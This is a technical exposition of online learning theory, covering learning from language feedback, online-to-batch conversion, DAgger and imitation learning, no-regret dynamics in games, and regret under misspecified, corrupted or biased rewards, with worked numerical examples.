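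The consensus step matters when comments identify a good action without revealing rewards. Suppose every comment is "headline 7 is one of the best", and the rewards can be anything consistent with that. For each other headline, some surviving hypothesis gives it the maximum reward of 1, tied with headline 7. Optimism alone therefore ranks all the headlines equally, however many comments arrive. With the consensus step, HELiX chooses headline 7 after one comment.

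Xu and colleagues use this kind of problem to show that the transfer eluder dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. The problem is trivial, but its dimension is infinite because two hypotheses can assign different rewards to headline 3 however many comments the learner sees. The ordinary eluder dimension can also be large for easy problems, but here the mismatch arises because the learner doesn't need to know the rewards at all. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for a measure based on the information that feedback gives about the best action, as the information ratio does for bandits.

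### The regret bound

If N is the number of hypotheses and $d_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension, the regret of HELiX is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\ln N)^{1/4}\sqrt{d_{TE}},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The power of 3/4 comes from the allowance in step 1. Because the proof assumes only that the verifier's loss is between 0 and 1, chance can change the difference between two hypotheses' total losses by about $\sqrt{T}$ over T rounds. HELiX therefore needs an allowance of order $\sqrt{T}$, and has to keep every hypothesis whose total loss is within that allowance of the lowest. The counting argument for the eluder dimension gives regret of order $\sqrt{d_{TE} \times \text{allowance} \times T}$, which is $\sqrt{d_{TE}}\,T^{3/4}$.

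With a squared loss like the one for star ratings, a logarithmic allowance is enough, as in ordinary least squares. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{d_{TE}\,T\ln N}$.

The general bound is very loose for easy problems. In the example with five reasoning steps and a correction after each failure, the learner fails at most five times, but with the constants from the proof, the general bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 370,000 rounds.

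Errors in the learner's understanding also add to the bound. If the learner misjudges rewards under a hypothesis by up to 0.05, the bound grows by 0.1 per round, and regret per round may not go to zero. If the verifier's expected loss for the true hypothesis is up to $\Delta$ above the minimum, the bound grows by a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round.

### A language model in place of each step

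No computer can list every text hypothesis, so Xu and colleagues approximate HELiX with a language model:

| Part of HELiX | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| The surviving hypotheses | The model writes three guesses about the environment that fit the history, with a best action for each |
| The reward mapping | A model scores every proposed action under every guess, from 0 to 1 |
| Consensus | An action that has the top score under every guess |
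| Optimism | The action with the highest score under any guess |

There is no separate verifier. The method relies on the model to write only guesses that fit the comments.

The experiments test this on two games, Battleship and Minesweeper. In Battleship, the model has 20 turns to sink three hidden ships on a grid. After each shot, it reads whether it hit a ship and which one, and it sees a map of all its shots. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, and each uncovered square shows how many mines are next to it. Both games have hidden rewards, such as 0.5 for hitting a ship without sinking it. The baseline is the same model writing one guess and one action per turn.

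HELiX earned more total reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. A version without the consensus step did worse. With three guesses per turn, HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which Anthropic released in 2024, and the size of the gain may be different with current models. The comments came from fixed game rules, so they are easier to interpret than a person's remarks.

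The optimistic step is probably the weakest part of the approximation. The model chooses each action for one of the guesses, so the action scores close to 1 under that guess. The highest scores are therefore nearly tied, and HELiX breaks exact ties in favour of whatever the model wrote first. A variant subtracts the average score of random actions under the same guess, which favours guesses specific enough to separate good actions from bad ones. This variant did better than the other versions in both games.

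Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand to see whether the language model's guesses included the true hypothesis. They did in about 96% of turns. The exact algorithm can never recover the true hypothesis after eliminating it, but the language model can, because it writes new guesses each turn.

They also conjecture that the baseline has no regret guarantee in general. It resembles a greedy learner that picks one hypothesis consistent with the history and acts on it. Such a learner can fail even in a bandit with two actions.

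### Words as a supplement

Other methods use words to steer an algorithm that learns mainly from another signal. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) uses a dueling bandit to help a user choose a language model. After each comparison, the user can add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". An auxiliary language model decides which candidates fit the comment, and the algorithm adds a limited bonus to their upper confidence bounds. If the auxiliary model misreads the comment, the algorithm may explore the wrong candidates first, but it doesn't rule any out.

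The learner can also write its own feedback. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes down a lesson after each episode and later retrieves lessons with a UCB rule that treats a lesson's past usefulness as its reward. Together with an extra reward for partial progress, this improved on the standard training method GRPO by 8.9% on Minesweeper. Such lessons add no information about the environment beyond what the agent has already experienced, so they can help only by making better use of that experience.

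### Hindsight instructions

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies comments that describe what the learner did. Suppose a person tells a robot to go to the kitchen, but it ends up in the bedroom. A teacher then gives the instruction for which the robot's route would have been correct, "go to the bedroom". Giving this instruction takes no expertise, whereas demonstrating the right route might require special equipment.

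In round $t$, the learner gets an instruction $x_t$ and a context $s_t$, and gives a response $y_t$. The hidden reward is $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe this response with the original instruction. Regret compares this reward with the highest reward any response could have achieved. The reward also depends on how varied the teacher's language is. If the teacher has ten equally likely ways to describe the correct response, the reward for that response is only 0.1.

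A learner that gets hindsight instructions may still need to try many responses. Misra and colleagues prove that with $K$ possible responses, regret over $T$ rounds can be of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as in an ordinary bandit. In their hard example, the teacher has only two instructions and uses each half the time for nearly every response. One response gets the first instruction slightly more often, and the learner has to find it. A robot that makes 20 moves with four options each has about a trillion possible routes, so this bound rules out learning in practice without further assumptions.

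They therefore assume that the teacher's probabilities have the form

$$P(x \mid y, s) = \langle f(x), g(y,s)\rangle,$$

where both vectors have d coordinates. The learner knows g, which describes responses, but has to learn f, which describes instructions. Their algorithm, LORIL, fits f to the teacher's past descriptions by maximum likelihood and adds the same kind of bonus as LinUCB. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln|\mathcal{F}|}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidates for f. This doesn't depend on the number of responses or instructions. The robot's trip to the bedroom was a failure, but the description helps it follow later instructions to go there.

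In a simulation that satisfied the assumption, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method. The assumption didn't hold in a second task, which was to choose the image that matched an instruction, and there LORIL had 4.8% less regret. Misra and colleagues point out that neither task was meant to make exploration difficult.

### Testing a requirement before accepting it

A learner that misreads a comment can rule out the right answer permanently. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, address this with an algorithm called TRACE. It assumes that the user has a few fixed requirements, such as a film's decade and genre, and that they all belong to a known list of candidates. TRACE keeps a set of accepted requirements, which is empty at first, and repeats these steps:

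1. It picks a candidate requirement to test.
2. It generates outputs that meet this candidate and all the accepted requirements, and reads a comment on each.
3. If a comment contradicts any of these requirements, it rejects the candidate. If the candidate survives a fixed number of outputs, TRACE accepts it.
4. If a comment names a requirement, TRACE saves it as a candidate for a later test.

Suppose TRACE is testing "made in the 1980s". The comment "I wanted something from the 90s" refutes this candidate and suggests another. The comment "I wanted a comedy" also suggests a candidate, but it doesn't refute any.

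The goal is to end with an output that meets every requirement, so the theory does not penalize bad outputs along the way. If TRACE can only detect contradictions, it picks candidates at random and needs on the order of H tests, where H is the number of candidates. If it can also recognize the requirements named in comments, it needs on the order of K/p tests, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the minimum probability of extracting a missing one when a comment refutes a candidate. The number of outputs per test depends on how reliably comments refute bad candidates. If each comment does so with probability 0.2, a bad candidate survives 15 outputs about 3.5% of the time.

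With 1,000 candidates, four true requirements and p = 0.5, H is 125 times as large as K/p. The constants in the proofs reduce this advantage. For a 95% chance of success, the two bounds are about 5,100 and 1,100 tests.

The second bound also needs strong conditions. TRACE must never extract a false requirement, and every wrong candidate must be incompatible with the true requirements. A wrong decade meets the second condition if the user wants films from one decade only. "Under two hours" fails it if the user has no preference about length, and TRACE could waste tests on such harmless candidates.

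The main experiment used 100 simulated users with hidden requirements for films. When each method could show at most 20 recommendation lists, TRACE's final list satisfied 73% of users, compared with at most 42% for methods that prompt a language model. With a limit of 60 lists, the figures were 86% and at most 48%. All the methods received the same information about which requirements a list had violated.

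But the prompting methods used Qwen3-4B, a small model, while TRACE used hand-written rules to interpret the simulated users' standard phrases. When Li and colleagues had a language model detect contradictions instead, the version without named requirements eventually found a suitable list for 21% of users, down from 57%. The results therefore support TRACE's search method more than its ability to interpret ordinary language.

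A comparison under the same rules isolates the value of testing. At its default settings, TRACE satisfied 90% of users, while the best method that accepted named requirements immediately satisfied 23%. When half of the named requirements were replaced with wrong ones, these figures fell to 60% and 8%, though contradiction detection remained accurate in this test. Testing gave no advantage on two guessing games with clear hints, where both approaches succeeded at least 99% of the time.

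A system can identify the requirements and still produce an output that doesn't meet them. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, TRACE accepted all the true requirements in 84% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the final plan passed every check in only 16% of cases with Qwen3-4B, compared with 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

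## From low regret to a good policy

A regret bound limits the total loss over a run. Users often also want a single policy to keep when the learning stops, such as a treatment rule at the end of a medical trial. Low regret is some evidence that this policy is good, but weaker evidence than one might expect.

### Drawing one policy at random

Suppose a learner in a stochastic environment has played the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and $f(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in one round. Pick one of the T policies with equal probability and call it $\hat\pi$. Its expected shortfall against the best policy $\pi^*$ is

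$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\pi^*) - f(\hat\pi)\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[f(\pi^*) - f(\pi_t)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,R(T)}{T}.$$

This step is *online-to-batch conversion*. If the regret is $\sqrt{10T}$, the expected shortfall falls to 0.01 after 100,000 rounds.

A randomly drawn round may still be one in which the learner was testing a bad action. In a bandit with ten actions, the user can avoid the random draw by keeping the action that the learner took most often. The learner took that action in at least a tenth of the rounds, so its expected shortfall is at most ten times the regret per round, or 0.1 after 100,000 rounds. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a random draw.

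Predictions are easier because the user can average them. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for a convex loss and independent examples from one distribution, the average of the T predictors has an expected excess loss of at most the expected regret divided by T. Each predictor depends only on earlier examples, so its loss on the next example is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. With 1,000 experts and logarithmic loss, total regret is at most 6.9, so guaranteeing an expected excess loss of at most 0.01 takes about 700 examples. For a general convex loss between 0 and 1, the exponential weights bound requires about 35,000.

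Equal weighting gives the poor early policies as much influence as the later ones. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) instead chooses the weights from the data. Its guarantee is never worse than that of a uniform draw, and the method gains most when policy quality varies widely during the first half of the run.

### Why the last policy may be bad

A bound on total regret doesn't guarantee that the last policy is a good one to choose, even though it is based on the most data. A learner with total regret of 1,000 over 100,000 rounds could have had no regret in the first 99,000 rounds and a regret of 1 in each of the last 1,000.

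*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows that an algorithm can satisfy an optimal regret bound and still make infinitely many mistakes of the worst possible size, as long as they become rare enough. In medicine, such an algorithm could keep giving some patients the worst treatment however long it ran, though less and less often.

An older kind of guarantee, *probably approximately correct* (PAC), bounds the number of mistakes instead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$ in at most a fixed number of episodes. This guarantee has the opposite weakness, because it allows the learner to lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever, and many PAC algorithms do in fact stop improving once they reach their target.

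No algorithm can have both a PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and sublinear expected regret on every two-action bandit. If a learner has some chance of permanently stopping action 2 after finitely many tries, it could also do so in an environment where action 2 is slightly better, and its expected regret there would be linear. So sublinear expected regret requires trying both actions infinitely often, which means no fixed number can bound the mistakes.

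Dann and colleagues propose a stronger condition, *uniform-PAC*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the limit on the number of mistakes holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Suppose the limit is $10/\varepsilon^2$. Over an infinite run, at most 1,000 episodes have a shortfall above 0.1, and at most 100,000 have one above 0.01. The policies therefore converge to optimal ones. The kth largest shortfall is at most $\sqrt{10/k}$, and adding these up over T episodes gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{10T}$.

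Standard optimistic algorithms don't meet this condition, because their bonuses contain $\ln T$ and keep growing for actions they have stopped taking. The paper's algorithm, UBEV, uses bonuses of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state-action pair. In simulations with up to 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version that differed essentially only in its bonuses.

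Under Uniform-PAC, the learner may still stay wrong forever with probability up to $\delta$, so its expected regret can be linear. Uniform-PAC also bounds the number of bad episodes but not when they occur, so episode 100,000 could be one of them.

For convex losses, *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) shows how to make the last point good after a known number of rounds. The method plays the running average of any online learning algorithm's suggestions and gives the algorithm the slope of the loss at that average. After T rounds, the last point played has an expected excess loss of at most the regret bound divided by T. This works for fitting a model's parameters but not for choosing headlines, since a site can't show the average of two headlines.

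### Finding the best action and earning reward

Minimizing regret can be the wrong method when the aim is to find the best action quickly. Brukhim and colleagues prove this with a class of problems similar to the earlier class with informative actions. In a small version, two ordinary actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0.9999, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A third action has a mean reward of 0.51 if the first action is better and 0.49 if the second is. All rewards have noise of variance 1.

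The third action reveals the answer after roughly 10,000 tries, each losing about 0.5, for a total loss of about 5,000. Comparing the ordinary actions directly takes on the order of 100 million rounds. A learner that picks an ordinary action and never tests anything loses at most 1 over the first 10,000 rounds.

For any number d, there is a class in which identifying the best action with probability 3/4 takes between d and 80d queries. Any algorithm that can do this within T queries has expected regret of at least d/128 in some environment of the class. UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ on the same class. When T is of order d and d is large, $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ is far below d/128, so no algorithm can have both the optimal query complexity and the optimal regret at that time scale. The conflict disappears once T is much larger than $d^2$, because a loss of order d is then small compared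 with $\sqrt{T}$.

Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz had proved a related result in 2011, that keeping regret low limits how reliably a learner can recommend the best action after T rounds. Suppose two actions differ by 0.5, again with noise of variance 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner with the lowest possible regret tries the worse action only about 55 times, for a regret of about 28. Splitting the rounds evenly raises the regret to 250, but the probability of recommending the wrong action then falls exponentially with T, rather than only like a power of T. A trial that will decide the treatment of millions of later patients may therefore justify more regret than the patients in the trial would choose.

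### DAgger

No-regret learning can also produce a good policy when the learner sees no rewards. In *imitation learning*, the learner copies an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records the expert and trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state.

The copy's own actions determine which states it reaches. One mistake can take a car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove and the copy has no data. If the copy makes mistakes at a rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, the extra cost over $H$ steps can be of order $H^2\varepsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 1,000, so the guarantee does not rule out the whole drive going wrong.

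Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy drives, and the expert labels every state it visits with the correct action.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
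4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

Each round supplies a loss function. If $d_{\pi_t}$ is the distribution of states that the current policy visits, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how badly $\pi$ imitates the expert in state s, then

$$\ell_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_t}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The learner has full feedback, because the expert's labels show how every policy would have done on these states. Its own loss, $\ell_t(\pi_t)$, is its error on the states that it visits itself, which is what matters when it drives alone. If the average regret is $\gamma_T$, and the best fixed policy has an average loss of $\varepsilon_T$ over all the rounds, then

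$$\min_{t}\,\ell_t(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi_t) \;\le\; \varepsilon_T + \gamma_T.$$

So at least one of the policies imitates the expert well on the states it visits, and a policy drawn at random does so on average.

Training on all past data means following the leader, which failed on the alternating sequence of 0s and 1s. Following the leader works here if the loss is strongly convex, because the leader then changes only slightly from round to round. Any other no-regret algorithm would also work.

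Low regret isn't enough for good driving. Some policy in the class must imitate the expert well on all the collected states, including the strange ones that early policies reached, or $\varepsilon_T$ will be large. Mistakes must also be recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is at most about $uH\varepsilon_T$. With $u = 5$ and the numbers above, this bound is 5 instead of 1,000. But beside a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the advantage disappears.

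Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with one lap each, DAgger's policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get free because it had been stuck during training and received labels for those states. On handwriting recognition, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of the input, the gain was much smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters predicted correctly.

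### When asking the expert beats copying

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that part of DAgger's theoretical advantage came from a poor analysis of copying. They train the copy with logarithmic loss, which scores the probability the copy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a class of N policies, then after n demonstrations the probability that the copy departs from the expert at least once in an episode is of order $\ln N/n$. An episode with a departure loses at most R, the range of the total reward, so the expected loss in reward is of order $R\ln N/n$, with no extra factor of H. Without further assumptions on the policy class, interaction can't improve on this in the worst case.

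Interaction can still help in several ways, including by reducing the total cost of expert labelling. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses a version of DAgger in which the expert labels single states. If a label costs C times as much as one step of a demonstration, this version has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 50 for R = 100 and u = 2.

Another reason is that a small model may be unable to represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) considers learners that can represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the policy. For example, an expert who chooses between equally good routes out of habit is hard to copy exactly, but the value function only has to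 give both routes the same value. The table shows which assumptions are enough for efficient learning when episodes have more than one step.

| The learner's class contains | Copying demonstrations | Asking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Enough | Enough |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough |
| Only the reward function | Not enough | Not enough |

The hard example for copying has only two candidate value functions and two steps, yet the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states. A single question about a state the expert never visits would identify the right candidate.

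The OVI algorithm learns one step of the episode at a time. It queries the expert for actions in the states its earlier steps lead to, then repeatedly finds the candidate value function under which the expert most outperforms the current policy, and updates the policy by exponential weights. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 neurons per layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was equally large but got worse as it shrank, while OVI performed well even with two neurons per layer. Under the general guarantee, halving the error takes 16 times as many queries, although a variant reduces this to four times.

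The expert may also know things that the learner doesn't. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on planning problems, DAgger gave meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information, and only marginal gains otherwise. Language models now learn in a similar way through *on-policy distillation*, which *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses alongside DAgger. A small model writes its own responses, and a larger one supplies its probabilities for the next token at each position.

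Behaviour cloning has a further weakness in games with several agents, because demonstrations of good play between experts don't show how to respond to an opponent who plays differently. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that interaction can improve on behaviour cloning in such games.

### Two players with opposed interests

If several learners play against each other, each one is part of the others' environment, so the guarantees have to hold against an adversary. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $g(p,q)$ be the row player's expected gain when the row and column players choose actions with probabilities $p$ and $q$, respectively. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

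Suppose both players use no-regret algorithms, with regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their average policies over T rounds. The row player's regret bound says that no fixed policy would have gained more than $R_1/T$ per round above what that player actually earned. Because g is linear in q, playing against the sequence $q_1, \dots, q_T$ is the same on average as playing against $\bar q$. The same holds for the column player, and combining the two bounds gives

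$$\max_p g(p,\bar q) - \min_q g(\bar p,q) \;\le\; \frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the total the players could gain by deviating from their average policies, so those policies converge to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, exponential weights brings this total below 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. The same argument applies to the preference games used to train language models.

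The policies themselves need not converge. Suppose both players start with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and use exponential weights with a learning rate of 1. Paper does well against so much rock, so after four rounds both play paper 61% of the time. Scissors then does well, and after eight rounds both play it 71% of the time. The policies keep circling the equilibrium of one third each, moving further away from it. Low regret requires smaller learning rates, which slow the cycle. The average policy over many rounds then approaches one third each, but the last policy may still be a poor one to keep.

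*Last-iterate convergence* means that the current policy approaches equilibrium. *Optimistic* versions of the algorithms achieve this by using the latest loss as a forecast of the next one, which damps the cycle. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that optimistic exponential weights converges in this sense when the equilibrium is unique. But Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even with two actions per player, because old losses influence the policy for too long. Optimistic gradient descent converges faster. Its distance from equilibrium, measured by the same total gain, is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

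The results above assume full feedback. Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that under bandit feedback, players who don't communicate can't guarantee a last-iterate rate better than $T^{-1/4}$, while average policies achieve $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, the average policy needs 10,000 rounds to get within 0.01, and the last policy needs at least 100 million.

### General games and swap regret

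In games that aren't zero-sum, or have more than two players, low regret leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of actions where no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. It follows directly from the definition of regret that if every player has low regret, the distribution of their past play is approximately such an equilibrium.

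Having no regret is a weak condition. Suppose two players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat this forever. Every round is a tie, and any fixed action would also have earned zero on average, so neither player has any regret. But either player could have won every round by playing paper instead of rock, scissors instead of paper, and rock instead of scissors.

*Swap regret* detects this. It compares the learner with every rule $\phi$ that replaces each action by another:

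$$R_{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(x_t(\phi(a_t)) - x_t(a_t)\big).$$

In the example, ordinary regret after 300 rounds is 0 and swap regret is 300. If all players have low swap regret, the record of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. If a mediator drew a combination of actions from such an equilibrium and privately told each player what to do, nobody would gain by disobeying.

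Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to get low swap regret from an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its N actions, with each copy handling the rounds in which the learner takes that action. The copies' regrets add up to order $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for ordinary regret. With a million actions, reducing swap regret to 0.1 per round takes about 1.4 billion rounds, while reducing ordinary regret to the same level takes about 1,400 (ignoring constants).

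In 2023, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and independently Yuval Dagan and colleagues, found methods that need only about $(\ln N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds for a swap regret of $\varepsilon$ per round. This bound has no factor of N, but it grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. If the exponent were exactly $1/\varepsilon$, a million actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would take about 250 billion rounds, more than the 2007 method needs, while $\varepsilon = 0.25$ would take about 36,000. Both groups also proved lower bounds showing that a learner can't avoid the factor of N without rapid growth in $1/\varepsilon$.

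## Assumptions the guarantees depend on

A regret bound is a theorem, so an algorithm's regret can exceed it only by chance or because one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Some false assumptions add a constant loss to every round, and others make sublinear regret impossible for any learner. Sometimes the bound still holds but no longer measures what the designer cares about.

### A model class without the true model

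Suppose that no linear function of $d$ features gives the mean rewards exactly, but one comes within $\varepsilon$ of every action's mean. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves that a learner relying on linearity can then lose about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round, which is $\sqrt d$ times the approximation error.

To see where the $\sqrt d$ comes from, write the mean reward of action a as $\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle + \Delta(a)$, with $|\Delta(a)| \le \varepsilon$. The learner tries actions in proportions $\rho(a)$, often enough for the noise to average out, and fits a linear model by least squares. With $G = \sum_a \rho(a)\phi(a)\phi(a)^\top$, its prediction for an action b differs from $\langle\theta,\phi(b)\rangle$ by

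$$\sum_a \rho(a)\Delta(a)\,\phi(b)^\top G^{-1}\phi(a) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_a \rho(a)\,\big|\phi(b)^\top G^{-1}\phi(a)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\phi(b)^\top G^{-1}\phi(b)}.$$

The last step holds because an average is never larger than the root mean square. Under an optimal design, the final square root is at most $\sqrt d$ for every action. Small errors on the actions the learner tried can therefore add up to an error of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ on another action, and a learner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward can end up with one that is worse than the best by about twice that amount.

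For A actions, the paper's regret bound is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln(AT)} + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\ln T$. Ignoring logarithms, the second term is larger once T exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100 features, this happens after 10,000 rounds, and the bound then allows regret of about 0.1 per round.

No algorithm can remove this term in general. The counterexample, like the one for MDPs with a linear $Q^*$, gives each action its own direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. One good action has reward δ and the rest have reward 0. A linear function whose coefficients point in the good action's direction gives that action δ and the others almost 0, so it is within ε of the true rewards. But the learner still has to try the actions one by one to find the good one. This construction works for δ of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\ln A}$, and for δ of about 3ε with a million actions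 and 1,000 features.

Supervised learning doesn't have this problem. Lattimore and colleagues note that with n random examples, the mean squared error of a linear fit is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, with no factor of d on the second term. That error is averaged over the distribution that produced the data, while an interactive learner seeks out the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be where the model's error is largest.

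In reinforcement learning, the errors can also accumulate over the steps of an episode. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) combines $H/2$ bandit problems to prove a lower bound for approximately linear MDPs that includes a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,HT$.

These are worst cases, and a wrong model can still rank the best action first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a *robust region* of problems in which epsilon-greedy and LinUCB have sublinear regret even though the rewards aren't linear.

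### Misspecification under a KL penalty

With a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a small reward error costs only its square. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, use this to analyse a class whose best member is within ζ of the true reward everywhere. Their algorithm adds ζ to the usual optimistic bonus and draws actions from the resulting Gibbs policy. They give a regularized regret of order

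$$\eta\big(d_E\ln(|\mathcal F|T/\delta) + T\zeta^2\big),$$

where $d_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension. With ζ = 0.01, the second term is 0.0001 per round for η = 1 and 0.01 for η = 100. For episodes of H steps it becomes $\eta H^3T\zeta^2$, which is 0.8 per episode with 20 steps and η = 1, when an episode can earn at most 20.

The second term is probably too small when there are many features. In the example with nearly perpendicular directions, setting $\eta = 2\ln A/\delta$ makes the regularized optimum take the good action nearly always, so a learner that hasn't found this action has regret of about $\delta/2$ per round. But $\eta\zeta^2$ is only about $16\,\delta(\ln A)^2/d$, which is far smaller for large $d$, and over a long enough search the first term of the bound doesn't make up the difference. The quadratic dependence on $\zeta$ is plausible, but a correct bound would need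 another factor that grows with $d$.

The algorithm also requires the value of ζ. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses and learning which copy to trust. They leave open what happens when reward errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Other research suggests that the KL penalty alone may not protect the learner in that case.

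### Corrupted rewards

A competitor might pay for fake clicks on some headlines. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) models this as a stochastic bandit in which an adversary alters some of the rewards. The total corruption C is the largest change to any action's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

UCB can perform badly even when an adversary corrupts only a few rewards. Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the adversary replaces the better action's reward with 0 whenever the learner takes it. With the bonuses given earlier and δ = 0.05, UCB takes the better action only about 400 times in a million rounds. By altering at most that many rewards, the adversary raises the learner's regret to about 200,000.

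Exp3 is more robust because it makes no assumption about how rewards are generated. If the adversary must choose its changes before the learner draws an action, regret measured in true rewards is at most 2C larger than regret measured in altered rewards. But Exp3 doesn't achieve the logarithmic regret that UCB does on easy problems. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presents an algorithm designed to combine robustness with logarithmic regret on easy problems, without needing to know C.

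For linear rewards with contexts, the best regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), where $d$ is the number of features, $T$ is the number of rounds and $C$ is the total corruption. Ignoring constants, with ten features and a million rounds, a total corruption of 1,000 (an average of 0.001 per round) doubles the bound compared with no corruption.

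A stronger adversary sees the learner's action before altering the reward. This can badly distort Exp3's estimates, which divide each observed loss by the action's probability. If the adversary alters rewards only when the learner takes an action that has probability 0.01, each unit of corruption changes the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) still gives an algorithm with regret $\sqrt{dT\ln A} + dC$ when the underlying rewards are adversarial too. The second term matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm needs to know an upper bound on $C$ in advance.

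### Biased rewards

Bounds like these are useful only if C grows more slowly than T. A bias of b in every round makes C equal to bT, so the bounds become linear in T.

Suppose a news site wants to show articles that readers find worthwhile, but records only clicks. Readers find article 1 worthwhile 60% of the time and article 2 only 40% of the time. Article 1 gets clicks from 60% of visitors, and article 2 gets clicks from 70% because its headline is exaggerated. UCB eventually shows article 2 on almost every visit. Its regret in clicks is logarithmic, as the theorem guarantees, but readers get about 0.2 fewer worthwhile articles per visit than if the site always showed article 1.

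If the true mean reward of action a is f(a) but the recorded mean is f(a) + b(a), the guarantee applies to f + b. The algorithm converges to the action that maximizes this sum, and that action's true mean reward can fall short of the best by up to the difference between the largest and smallest bias. A bias that is the same for every action doesn't change which action is best.

More data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong choice. The site can't detect the problem from clicks alone, because a site whose readers really did value article 2 70% of the time could produce the same clicks. (For written feedback, the unbiased-feedback assumption excludes such cases.) To correct the error, the site needs another signal, such as a reader survey. If surveys are accurate but expensive, the site can buy enough of them to compare the articles and then commit to one, for a total loss of order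 $T^{2/3}$, as with paid labels.

### Environments that change

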